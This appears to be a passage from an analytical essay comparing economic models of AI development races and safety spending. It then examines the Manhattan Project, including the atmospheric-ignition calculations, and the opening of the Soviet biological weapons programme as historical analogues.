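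The other reason is that more of the risk comes from the weaker competitor, which tends to be more reckless. In an earlier example with a capability gap of 0.3, m at 10 and η at 0.9, the leader chose a safety level of 0.38 and the laggard 0.18, and the risk was 68%. If γ falls to 0.5 and neither side changes its choice, the risk rises to 72%, because the laggard's carelessness now counts as much as the leader's. Once both sides adjust, the leader drops to about 0.27 and the laggard abandons safety entirely. This free riding raises the risk to 86% and accounts for most of the total increase.

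Secrecy changes which competitors are most dangerous. When each competitor knows only its own capability, a weak one expects to lose, and if enmity is below 1, it has some reason to be careful because its safety still affects the outcome. The most reckless competitors are then those with moderately high capability, which are also more likely to win.

The formula probably understates the danger from separate laboratories, because it averages their risks. If two programmes each have an independent 20% chance of causing an epidemic, the formula gives a 20% risk, but the chance of at least one epidemic is 36%.

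### Three laboratories racing through a takeoff

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models shared danger in more detail. It follows three AI laboratories through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

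A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories wipes out all of them. Keeping a capable model in use adds some danger every month, and training a stronger one adds more. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both dangers, and a year of it cuts all later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower laboratory therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but spends more months exposed to the danger at that level.

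The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize. Luck affects who wins it, as in the contest formula used earlier. A one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize.

Gan asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. For a racing laboratory, the required cut in the cumulative hazard is

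N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's figures, the required cut is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, it is only r, or 0.25%.

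The gap has two causes. First, a laboratory that speeds up endangers all three but counts only its own loss, which is why r is multiplied by three. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Second, each laboratory hopes to take the prize from the others, which adds 7.5 percentage points. Under a common rule, no laboratory can get ahead, so speeding up doesn't help any of them win the prize. The results below show the effect of removing each cause separately. The 37-month figure comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

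| What drives the laboratories | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing adds 69 percentage points of risk, but the share due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. Removing the externality first cuts the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the harm it does will take three times the risk for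 the same chance of a prize.

### How much of this is assumed

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose figures are judgements. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. Discounting and the externality accounted for only 0.75 of the 8.3 points needed, and the contest had to account for the rest, so much of its importance in the model follows from Gan's assumption.

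If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44% and the externality becomes the larger cause. If the risk is below about 12%, the other two motives alone would push laboratories past the assumed research share, so no contest, however weak, can reproduce it. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%. Those surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous than the average case. Nobody knows the risk at full speed, and the results depend heavily on it.

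The 69-month figure also depends on computing power doubling every six months throughout. Over that time it grows nearly 3,000-fold, so a laboratory devoting 0.06% of its computing power to research at the end would be using more for research than it owned in total at the start. The common rule maximises only the laboratories' own payoff, leaving out what customers lose by waiting for better models and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by no more than a year, the best it could achieve is a 30-month takeoff with a 47% risk.

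The model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing laboratories would raise the share they spend on research to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. Gan therefore expects safety audits, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, to reduce the danger without slowing the race.

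### More competitors

In Gan's model, more laboratories usually mean a faster race, because each newcomer is one more rival from whom the others can take the prize, and each laboratory ignores a larger share of the harm it does. Two laboratories would spend 11% of their computing power on research and run a 53% risk of disaster, while four or five would spend the maximum of 95% and run an 81% risk.

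This version assumes that, at a given speed, the total danger doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory instead adds its own danger, individual laboratories may slow down as more join, but in Gan's calculations the total risk still rises with each laboratory added, from one up to five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams usually make a race more dangerous. When teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ηn), where n is the number of teams and μ is the spread of capabilities. If μ is 1 and η is 0.9, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 44% to 78%. The exception, described earlier, is when teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary widely.

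In both models, each newcomer has its own resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead divide a fixed pool among more firms, and find that the industry moves resources from safety to speed. They also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

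Not all models give the same result. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies players whose activity threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, but adding more makes the race less reckless. The levels of activity that can last depend only on the most reckless player.

Most of these results favour mergers over new entrants, but they do not show how much a merger would help. Combining two American companies would remove one rival and leave the race with China in place. If Polborn's earlier model is right, a merger would accomplish little unless it removed the last rival. The merged company would also have more computing power than either had before, which Gan's comparison of three laboratories with two does not account for.

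### Publishing everything

Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the pace a common rule would set if each published all its capability research at once. They would share their discoveries, not just how capable each laboratory is. Everyone would then work from the same knowledge, so nobody could get ahead.

Full publication removes both causes of racing. When one laboratory makes a discovery, every laboratory advances by the same amount, so none gains an advantage. Each laboratory's research also affects the shared danger and the shared arrival date in the same proportion, so each laboratory weighs the two as the whole industry would. Removing only the contest would leave research at 0.33% of computing power, while full publication lowers it to 0.06%, the same level as under the common rule.

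No real industry publishes this completely. A company that delays releasing its findings keeps its lead during the delay, and one that holds back its best ideas has a reason to look for more. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, can read the publications too. The proposal could be disastrous if applied to pathogens. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that publishing the gene sequences of Ebola, influenza and other deadly pathogens has increased concern about terrorists obtaining them. Publication removes the advantage of being first only among those already in the race, and it may bring in others.

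### Does a worse disaster slow the race?

Presumably, competitors would be more careful if a disaster could kill everyone than if it would only be expensive. The basic model cannot address this, because in it a disaster is never worse than losing to the bitterest rival.

A small change gives severity its own number. Keep a safe win at 1, score a rival's safe win at 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and score a disaster at −C, where C is its cost. Putting these scores back on the basic model's scale from 0 to 1 gives an enmity of

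η = W/(1 + C)

A worse disaster therefore has the same effect as less enmity. For equal rivals with m at 5 and W at 0.9, the risk falls from 56% when C is 0 to 11% when C is 1, and reaches zero when C is 1.25. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly prove that average safety in their own model never falls, and may rise, as disasters become worse. Competitors become more careful because each can lower the risk by choosing a safer version of the technology.

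### The argument that the disaster cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, reaches the opposite conclusion. It considers two players who could each deploy AGI now. Suppose deployment costs I, the prize is worth V, the chance of a safe outcome is p, and the loser gets nothing. Then the payoffs are

Deploy first: pV − (1 − p)C − I

Let the rival deploy first: −(1 − p)C

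The cost of disaster, C, appears in both lines because a failed AGI ruins the player who waited as well as the one who deployed it. Subtracting one line from the other cancels C and leaves pV − I. A player will therefore deploy whenever the prize is worth more than I/p, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose p is 0.5, I is 10, V is 50 and C is 100. Deploying first has an expected payoff of −35, while waiting as the rival deploys yields −50. If C rises to 1,000, the payoffs become −485 and −500, so deploying first is still better by 15.

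Tan calls the range of prizes at which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region". In this example, they deploy for any prize above 20, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only above 120. When C is 1,000, the upper limit rises to 1,020, so a worse disaster widens the region. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait for a prize of 220 even in the milder case. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the same reasoning to Washington and Beijing, arguing that both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first.

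The result can be worse when players disagree about who is more careful. If a player thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, the costs no longer cancel. When C is 100, the extra safety is worth 10 to that player, which covers the cost of deployment, so it would deploy for any prize. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with C and is most dangerous when each player believes it is the safer one. By the same calculation, a player who admits to being less careful has less reason to deploy, though Tan does not pursue this case.

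On this view, a limited accident that shows how bad a disaster could be would do little to slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. Tan suggests sharing the prize. In the example with C at 100, promising the loser about 45% of the prize would make players wait as long as the planner would. Another option is a large deposit that a company forfeits if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate. Only the company that deploys would lose its deposit, so that cost would not cancel. But the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to one player, and Tan accepts that nobody could post that much if the disaster were global ruin.

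The algebra is correct, but it compares only the outcomes in which one player or the other deploys, and leaves out the one in which both wait. Tan's own contrast with nuclear deterrence shows why this omission matters. In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds fire can expect the peace to continue, so the harm war would cause gives it a reason to hold back. For AGI, the harm from a disaster cancels out only if a player that waits can expect its rival to deploy, with the same chance of disaster.

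### One table, two conclusions

Roussel and colleagues include the case where both sides wait. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% risk of causing a disaster. A state that pauses has no such risk and can still win, but it is slower. The contest formula used earlier gives each state's chance of winning. In the example below, the states are equally capable, decisiveness is 10 and the winner's advantage is 1. A state that races against a pausing rival then wins 82% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

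The table gives one state's payoff if a disaster would do as much harm as a safe win does good (C = 1), and if it would do four times that harm.

| This state's choice | Rival pauses, C = 1 | Rival races, C = 1 | Rival pauses, C = 4 | Rival races, C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| Race | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.18 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states race and get 0.28 each, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. When C is 4, each state does best by doing the same as its rival, so it will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race.

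The disaster cost, C, at which a state switches from racing to pausing depends on how much risk its own racing adds. If its rival pauses, racing adds 0.195 to the state's expected share of the prize and raises the chance of disaster from zero to 12.3%. Pausing is therefore better once C exceeds 0.195/0.123, or about 1.6. If its rival races, racing adds slightly more to the state's expected share, 0.243, but raises the chance of disaster by only 2.7 percentage points, from 12.3% to 15%. The state will therefore keep racing until C exceeds about 8.9.

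If a state's choice made no difference to the risk, no disaster would be bad enough to stop it from racing, which is Tan's result. His two players correspond to the columns in which the rival races, with the 2.7 points reduced to zero. The two papers' arithmetic is therefore consistent, but they differ on whether a state's restraint lowers the chance of disaster and whether it could lead both states to pause instead of one.

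A RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees with Roussel and colleagues. As Tan summarises it, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the RAND report describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his model starts when the rival is already accelerating. The distinction is fair, but it means his result assumes the rival behaviour that an agreement is meant to change.

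Two states are harder to restrain when one is ahead, because a disaster frightening enough to restrain the leader may not restrain the laggard. If the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by 0.2 and C is 2, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues predict that the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader is likely to win anyway and has little reason to take risks, while the laggard sees the leader's caution as its only chance to win.

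Roussel and colleagues think a mutual pause is becoming more plausible because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite statements by leading researchers, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and new government institutes for AI safety. This is good evidence of concern but weak evidence of what governments would give up for a pause. Rising fear alone has not been enough to produce one, and Tan notes that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 as the warnings grew louder.

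### What one side's restraint can change

The two-state table covers only one decision, but in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, one firm can respond to the other's actions. In the main version, each firm sees the other's progress immediately, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research.

The firms' behaviour depends on the hazard they face when they race, compared with two cutoffs:

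Lower cutoff: (1 − g)(α − β)

Upper cutoff: (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own progress, and β is how fast its rival's progress reduces that profit. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth firms get by racing together instead of pacing. Below it, both firms find racing worth the risk, and pacing cannot last. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a leader gives up if it paces while its rival keeps racing. Above it, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

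Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the table when C is 4. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead is better off slowing down if its rival will also pace after catching up. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down yields about 1.5% less than racing from the start, because the leader gains only a short period of safety and loses its lead.

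Faster safety research also favours pacing, because firms then give up less growth while waiting for it. Greater patience does too, because the worst dangers of a race come later. Unlike C, which measures how bad a disaster is, the hazard in this model measures how likely one is. A government that feared extinction more than lost profits would have stronger reasons to pace than these firms do.

This model also shows when Tan's cancellation holds. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so a firm that is level with a rival that always races cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival keeps advancing. A firm that is ahead can reduce it, but only until the rival catches up. In Gan's model, by contrast, each laboratory adds its own danger, so the cancellation is never complete. If one of three laboratories slowed to the pace of the common rule, the risk would fall from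 75% to 57%, partly because that laboratory had become safer and partly because its rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35%. This reduction is only 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

Even the direction of a rival's response is uncertain. In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint if the prize is large compared with the rest of what they have at stake, and speed up if it is small. The online experiment described earlier suggests that people respond to each other, but its players did not face a shared disaster. No one has measured how states or AI companies respond when they face one.

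The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarizes the usual case for racing as "if we don't build it, then they will". This is more accurate late in a race than early. While neither side can build the technology, waiting does not hand it to a rival. Tan agrees that reliable monitoring could calm the race at this stage, because a leader that knows its rival is years away can weigh the risk of disaster normally. Once both sides are close, the same monitoring could set off a sprint, so he would combine it with an agreement to share the prize.

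The belief that rivals will go ahead anyway is a poor reason to accept accidents at any stage of a biological weapons programme. Each programme creates its own danger, so a government that closes a dangerous laboratory prevents the leaks that laboratory would have caused, whatever its rivals do. Some AI accidents may be similar, if a company could lose control of a system that no one else was about to build. But if the main danger comes from the first system to pass a certain level of capability, a leader that stops alone only delays the disaster until the next developer reaches that level. The leading developers are months apart, so stopping alone would add little time for safety research.

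## The atomic bomb project as a race against Germany

The scientists who first urged Britain and the United States to build an atomic bomb expected Germany to build one regardless. The American programme, which became known as the Manhattan Project, therefore began as a race against a bitter enemy. Some of its members also feared for a time that the bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. This is the closest historical case to the models, and the records are detailed enough to show where the models do and don't fit.

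### From open papers to secret factories

In fission, a neutron splits a heavy nucleus and releases energy. If each split also frees enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction follows. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium in December 1938 and published almost at once. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, traces how fission research then became secret.

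Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet because he saw its military use. When news of fission reached him in New York in January 1939, he tried to stop others from publishing. The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi wanted to publish but gave way when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to hold back, and its papers in *Nature* that March and April showed that fission freed enough neutrons for a chain reaction. By the end of April, the German war office had a secret nuclear project.

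Nobody yet knew whether a bomb was practical. That depended on the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, estimated it at 44 tons, or 13 tons inside a shell that reflected neutrons. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, estimated it at "something like a pound or two". Most of the difference came from a better design, as Frisch and Peierls were the first to consider fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium.

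Later estimates of the physics were more accurate than estimates of the cost. In July 1941 the British government's MAUD committee reported that a bomb would need 10 kg of uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg of enriched uranium, but its design would have worked with less than half of that. The committee also estimated that a plant that could make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than 40 times as much.

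The American government was slow to commit. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that he had drafted with Szilard, but the committee Roosevelt set up achieved little. Its head filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists, and Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves took charge and the project received top priority. The United States had spent about $15 million on it in the previous three years and spent about $1.8 billion in the next three. Even so, the project cost only about as much as nine days of the American war effort. At its peak in June 1944 it employed some 125,000 people.

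### What changed as the uncertainty fell

Emery-Xu and colleagues explain this history as a rise in decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, nobody could say how much extra effort would improve a country's chances, and scientists went on publishing. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, the goal looked reachable, and the United States spent heavily and kept its results secret. They add that safety became a lower priority relative to performance, citing the government's decision to go ahead with the first test, code-named Trinity, despite Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere.

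Uncertainty did fall, but publishing is a poor measure of caution, because a paper on fission does not make a country's own bomb safer. Szilard thought secrecy was the cautious course. He began to press for it when estimates of critical mass were most uncertain. This suggests that he was motivated by fear of Germany, which corresponds to enmity rather than decisiveness in the model.

Confidence that a bomb is possible is also distinct from decisiveness, which is how much a small lead determines who finishes first. A government that learns a bomb is feasible has more reason to try, even if luck will still decide the winner. For most of the war, the Americans were unsure which method would work, so they tried several ways of separating uranium-235 at once and developed a plutonium bomb alongside the uranium one. Both types were ready within three days of each other, largely because the project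 could move money to whichever was falling behind.

The growth of the budget is a bigger problem for the model, which holds each competitor's capability fixed. The United States raised its spending more than a hundredfold. A competitor that can speed up by spending more money has less need to cut back on safety, so the model may exaggerate the danger from a rich country that is willing to spend.

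### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a small group led by J. Robert Oppenheimer met at Berkeley to discuss whether a fission bomb could set off a far more powerful fusion bomb. Edward Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Fusing two nitrogen nuclei would release a great deal of energy, and if that energy made the surrounding nuclei fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. An American test could have started this reaction as easily as a German one, so winning the race would not have protected anyone from it.

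Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, his superior. Compton later recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, soon to lead the project's theoretical division, had checked Teller's idea. In a 1991 interview printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Bethe said he found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and that Teller was very quickly convinced. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said in 1982 that in Oppenheimer's place he would not have bothered to make the trip. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, Teller gave the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski, whose fuller calculations Bethe credited with settling it.

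The best surviving account of the physics is a secret report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, the year after the test. They compared the rate at which fusing nuclei produce energy with the rate at which the hot electrons around them lose it as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The fire can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor", so any value above 1 means the fire dies out.

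Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the report made a deliberately pessimistic assumption, roughly that any two nuclei that touched would react and release the maximum possible energy. Even then, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature. Its lowest value was about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 million electronvolts (more than 100 billion degrees).

The margin at Trinity was much larger than that figure suggests. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, put the temperature of air heated by a bomb at a few million degrees, at which nitrogen nuclei hardly ever fuse. The 1946 figures imply that heating a large enough ball of air to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, while the Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting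 the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that only bombs that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration" could reach such temperatures.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still called for more work, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Researchers made the measurements in the early 1950s, using an accelerator built for the purpose at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed, so the true safety margin was wider. Bethe had also made a simpler argument, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020. The material around an exploding bomb is much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, so nuclear reactions must be rarer there than in stars, which burn slowly.

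### How much doubt remained at Trinity

Accounts disagree about how much the scientists at the test on 16 July 1945 feared that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller privately urged delay and that he and his colleagues stayed worried until the test was over. Bethe told Horgan that the idea never crossed his mind that day, and that he was worried a part he had helped design would make the bomb fizzle. Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe remembered as a joke to relieve the tension.

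James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, was less calm than Bethe. He wrote that the flash lasted so long that he thought for an instant the atmosphere had ignited. In a letter to Fermi that October, Teller said that the first test had carried a greater risk of this than a fusion bomb would, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was arguing for the fusion bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make its risks look small by comparison.

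Two popular figures for the risk are unreliable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating the odds at slightly less than one in three million. Bethe replied that she had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance at all. Jason Matheny, while director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, passed on a story that Fermi had put the probability as high as 10 percent and that physicists did the calculations only after the test. Bethe dated his own calculation to 1942, so the claim about timing is wrong if his memory is even roughly right. The confusion may have arisen because the written report is dated 1946.

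The physicists reached the right answer, but Ord criticises how they checked it. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted their country to have the bomb. He suggests that another team could have worked on the problem independently, and that a further team could have been told to make the strongest case against going ahead. He also points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which scientists from the same laboratory wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force.

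The atmospheric ignition calculation was less fragile than the one for Castle Bravo, because an error of a factor of three would have mattered little at the temperatures a bomb produces in air. But Castle Bravo went wrong because its designers had left out a reaction, and a wide margin does not protect against that kind of mistake. When a mistake could kill everyone, even a 1 percent chance of a flaw in the reasoning is far too high, and a few colleagues working in secret could not easily show that the chance was lower.

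The race is a poor explanation for these weaknesses. Three years passed between Teller's question and the test, which was ample time for a second team to check the work. Checking also didn't improve quickly after the war. The United States exploded more bombs in 1946 and 1948, before anyone had measured how nitrogen nuclei fuse. The race did contribute secrecy, which kept the question away from outside physicists who might have found a mistake.

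### A reactor in a city and other ordinary dangers

The first nuclear reactor is a better example of people choosing speed over caution. Compton had planned to build it in a forest outside Chicago, but a labour dispute delayed construction of the site. Fermi persuaded him that the reactor could be controlled safely, and Compton let him build it under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago, in the middle of the city. Compton did not ask the university's president, and later explained that the president could only have refused. The reactor ran on 2 December 1942 without harming anyone. At the time, the Americans thought Germany might be ahead, and the people who would have suffered from an accident had no say in the decision.

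Compton's two choices that year fit the version of the model in which a disaster can be worse than defeat. He was willing to lose to the Nazis to avoid the end of the world, but he accepted the risk of an accident in Chicago to save a few weeks.

Secrecy also caused dangers. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later described how workers at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium without knowing that it could start a chain reaction, because the army had told them as little as possible. They did not know that uranium dissolved in water needs a much smaller critical mass than uranium in a bomb. Feynman went to warn them, and the managers changed the plant.

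The best-known accidents happened too late to be explained by the race against Germany. On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was stacking bricks around a plutonium core at Los Alamos to bring it close to criticality. He dropped a brick onto the core, which set off a burst of radiation, and he died 25 days later. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was lowering a metal shell over the same core, using only a screwdriver to keep the shell from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Both men may have learned to work this way in the wartime rush, but they continued after they had no rival left to race. After Slotin's accident, Los Alamos stopped doing such experiments by hand and moved to remote control.

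The project did take safety seriously in some areas. Separating plutonium from used reactor fuel would have exposed workers to extreme radiation, so engineers ran the process remotely, using an early form of closed-circuit television. Ord calls the plant the world's first to be operated remotely. Nobody has added up what the project spent on precautions at different dates, so the claim that safety fell as a share of the effort remains untested.

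### What Germany had achieved

The two programmes were level for longer than their final results suggest.

| Date | Britain and the United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | American uranium committee set up in October | Secret war office project begins in April |
| 1940 | American physicists see in May that plutonium could fuel a bomb | German physicists see the same in July |
| 1942 | A test reactor produces more neutrons than it absorbs in July; full commitment in September; first chain reaction in December | A test reactor produces more neutrons than it absorbs in April; the programme then loses priority |
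| 1945 | Trinity test in July | A reactor comes close to a chain reaction, weeks before Allied troops arrive |

Germany fell behind in 1942, when the United States was about to expand its effort. German scientists had shown that a working reactor was within reach, but they did not press for the huge programme this could have justified, and an accident then damaged their test reactor. They had also dismissed graphite as a material for slowing neutrons after measuring it wrongly, which left them dependent on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The evidence suggests they never considered a fast-neutron bomb.

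Ord thinks a shortage of outstanding scientists held back the German bomb project more than a lack of money did. Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. Half of the German nuclear physicists cited before 1933 had emigrated, many driven out by Nazi persecution, and some helped build the Allied bomb.

The Allies knew little of this, and did surprisingly little spying on the German programme until after the Normandy landings of June 1944. Once the Chicago reactor worked, American scientists realised that Germany might have been running a reactor for years and producing radioactive material to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 some of them were studying which substances their own side could best use as poison. They dropped the idea after deciding that Germany was unlikely to try it. Overestimating Germany had nearly led the Americans to start a second dangerous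 programme, much as their mistaken belief in a missile gap later sped up their build-up.

In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an American unit that followed the advancing Allied armies, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States had therefore raced for more than two years against a rival that had stopped trying, and had known this for about eight months before the Trinity test.

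The estimate was wrong, but the decision to race was reasonable when the scientists made it. German scientists had discovered fission, Germany had started early, and a Nazi monopoly of the bomb would have been terrible. Better intelligence would not always have slowed the race, because before 1942 it would have shown that the German programme was keeping up. Ord adds that if Germany had known what the Americans were doing in 1942, it would very likely have expanded its own work.

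### Why the work went on without a rival

If fear of Germany had been the only motive, the project should have slowed down in the winter of 1944–45. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to deter a German bomb, and he resigned in December 1944 after hearing that there would not be one. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. Ord suggests that some scientists might have stopped work if they had learned in 1942 that Germany had given up. That is possible, but almost none stopped when they did learn it. By then the bomb was close to completion, which made it harder to leave.

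Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he "known that the Germans would not succeed" in building an atomic bomb. (Emery-Xu and colleagues mistakenly say he wrote this to Roosevelt, who had died in 1945.) His regret is evidence that fear of a German bomb started the race. It does not explain why the people running a programme of 125,000 workers carried on, because Einstein never worked on the project and his 1939 letter to Roosevelt led only to the small early committee.

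The United States was still at war with Japan. The main argument for using the bomb was that it could force Japan to surrender without an invasion, which many officials expected to kill far more people than the bombings would. The bomb had to be finished before the war ended to be of any use in it, so the approach of victory became a new reason to hurry.

Some American officials also had the Soviet Union in mind, although it was an ally. They hoped the bomb would end the war before Soviet troops could claim a share in the occupation of Japan, and would strengthen the American position in negotiations over Europe. Rotblat recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat published this four decades later, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the time he took charge of the project.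 Soviet spies were meanwhile stealing detailed information about the project. In 1944 the head of the Soviet programme noted that his latest batch of stolen documents ran to about 3,000 pages.

The project also had its own momentum. The government spent about half of the project's money in 1944 alone, so by the time the Alsos mission reported, finishing the bomb cost little compared with what had already been spent. Szilard, who had done more than anyone to start the race, met the future secretary of state James Byrnes in 1945 to argue for restraint. By Szilard's account, Byrnes answered that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. In July Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the surrender terms had been made public in detail and Japan had refused them, but the petition never reached him.

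The date of the Trinity test shows how far the motives had shifted. Truman was due to meet Stalin at Potsdam on 17 July, and Groves wanted a result before the talks. The test went ahead on the 16th after a night of thunderstorms, which made the path of the fallout harder to predict, and radioactive dust fell on ranches whose owners had not been warned. The haste endangered other people, but Germany had surrendered ten weeks earlier. Trinity therefore cannot show that the race against Germany made the Americans careless, although Emery-Xu and colleagues use it as evidence of this. The decision about the Chicago reactor is better evidence, though it is only one case and did no harm. The evidence that the Allies raced against a rival they had overestimated is much stronger than the evidence that they gave up safety to beat it.

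## The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme outlasted its American rival by more than twenty years. President Richard Nixon ended American work on such weapons, apart from defensive research, in November 1969. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971. By then there was no American offensive programme to race against. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons a few months later, and was in breach of it from the time it took effect in March 1975.

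The size of the programme is better documented than its purpose. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas based their 2012 history of the programme largely on interviews, because Russia keeps the archives closed. They spoke to about a dozen scientists who had worked in it, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the book by the Federation of American Scientists. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, warns that even managers on the programme's civilian side lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made decisions. Carus (2014), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the book, adds that outsiders know almost nothing about how the military meant to use the weapons.

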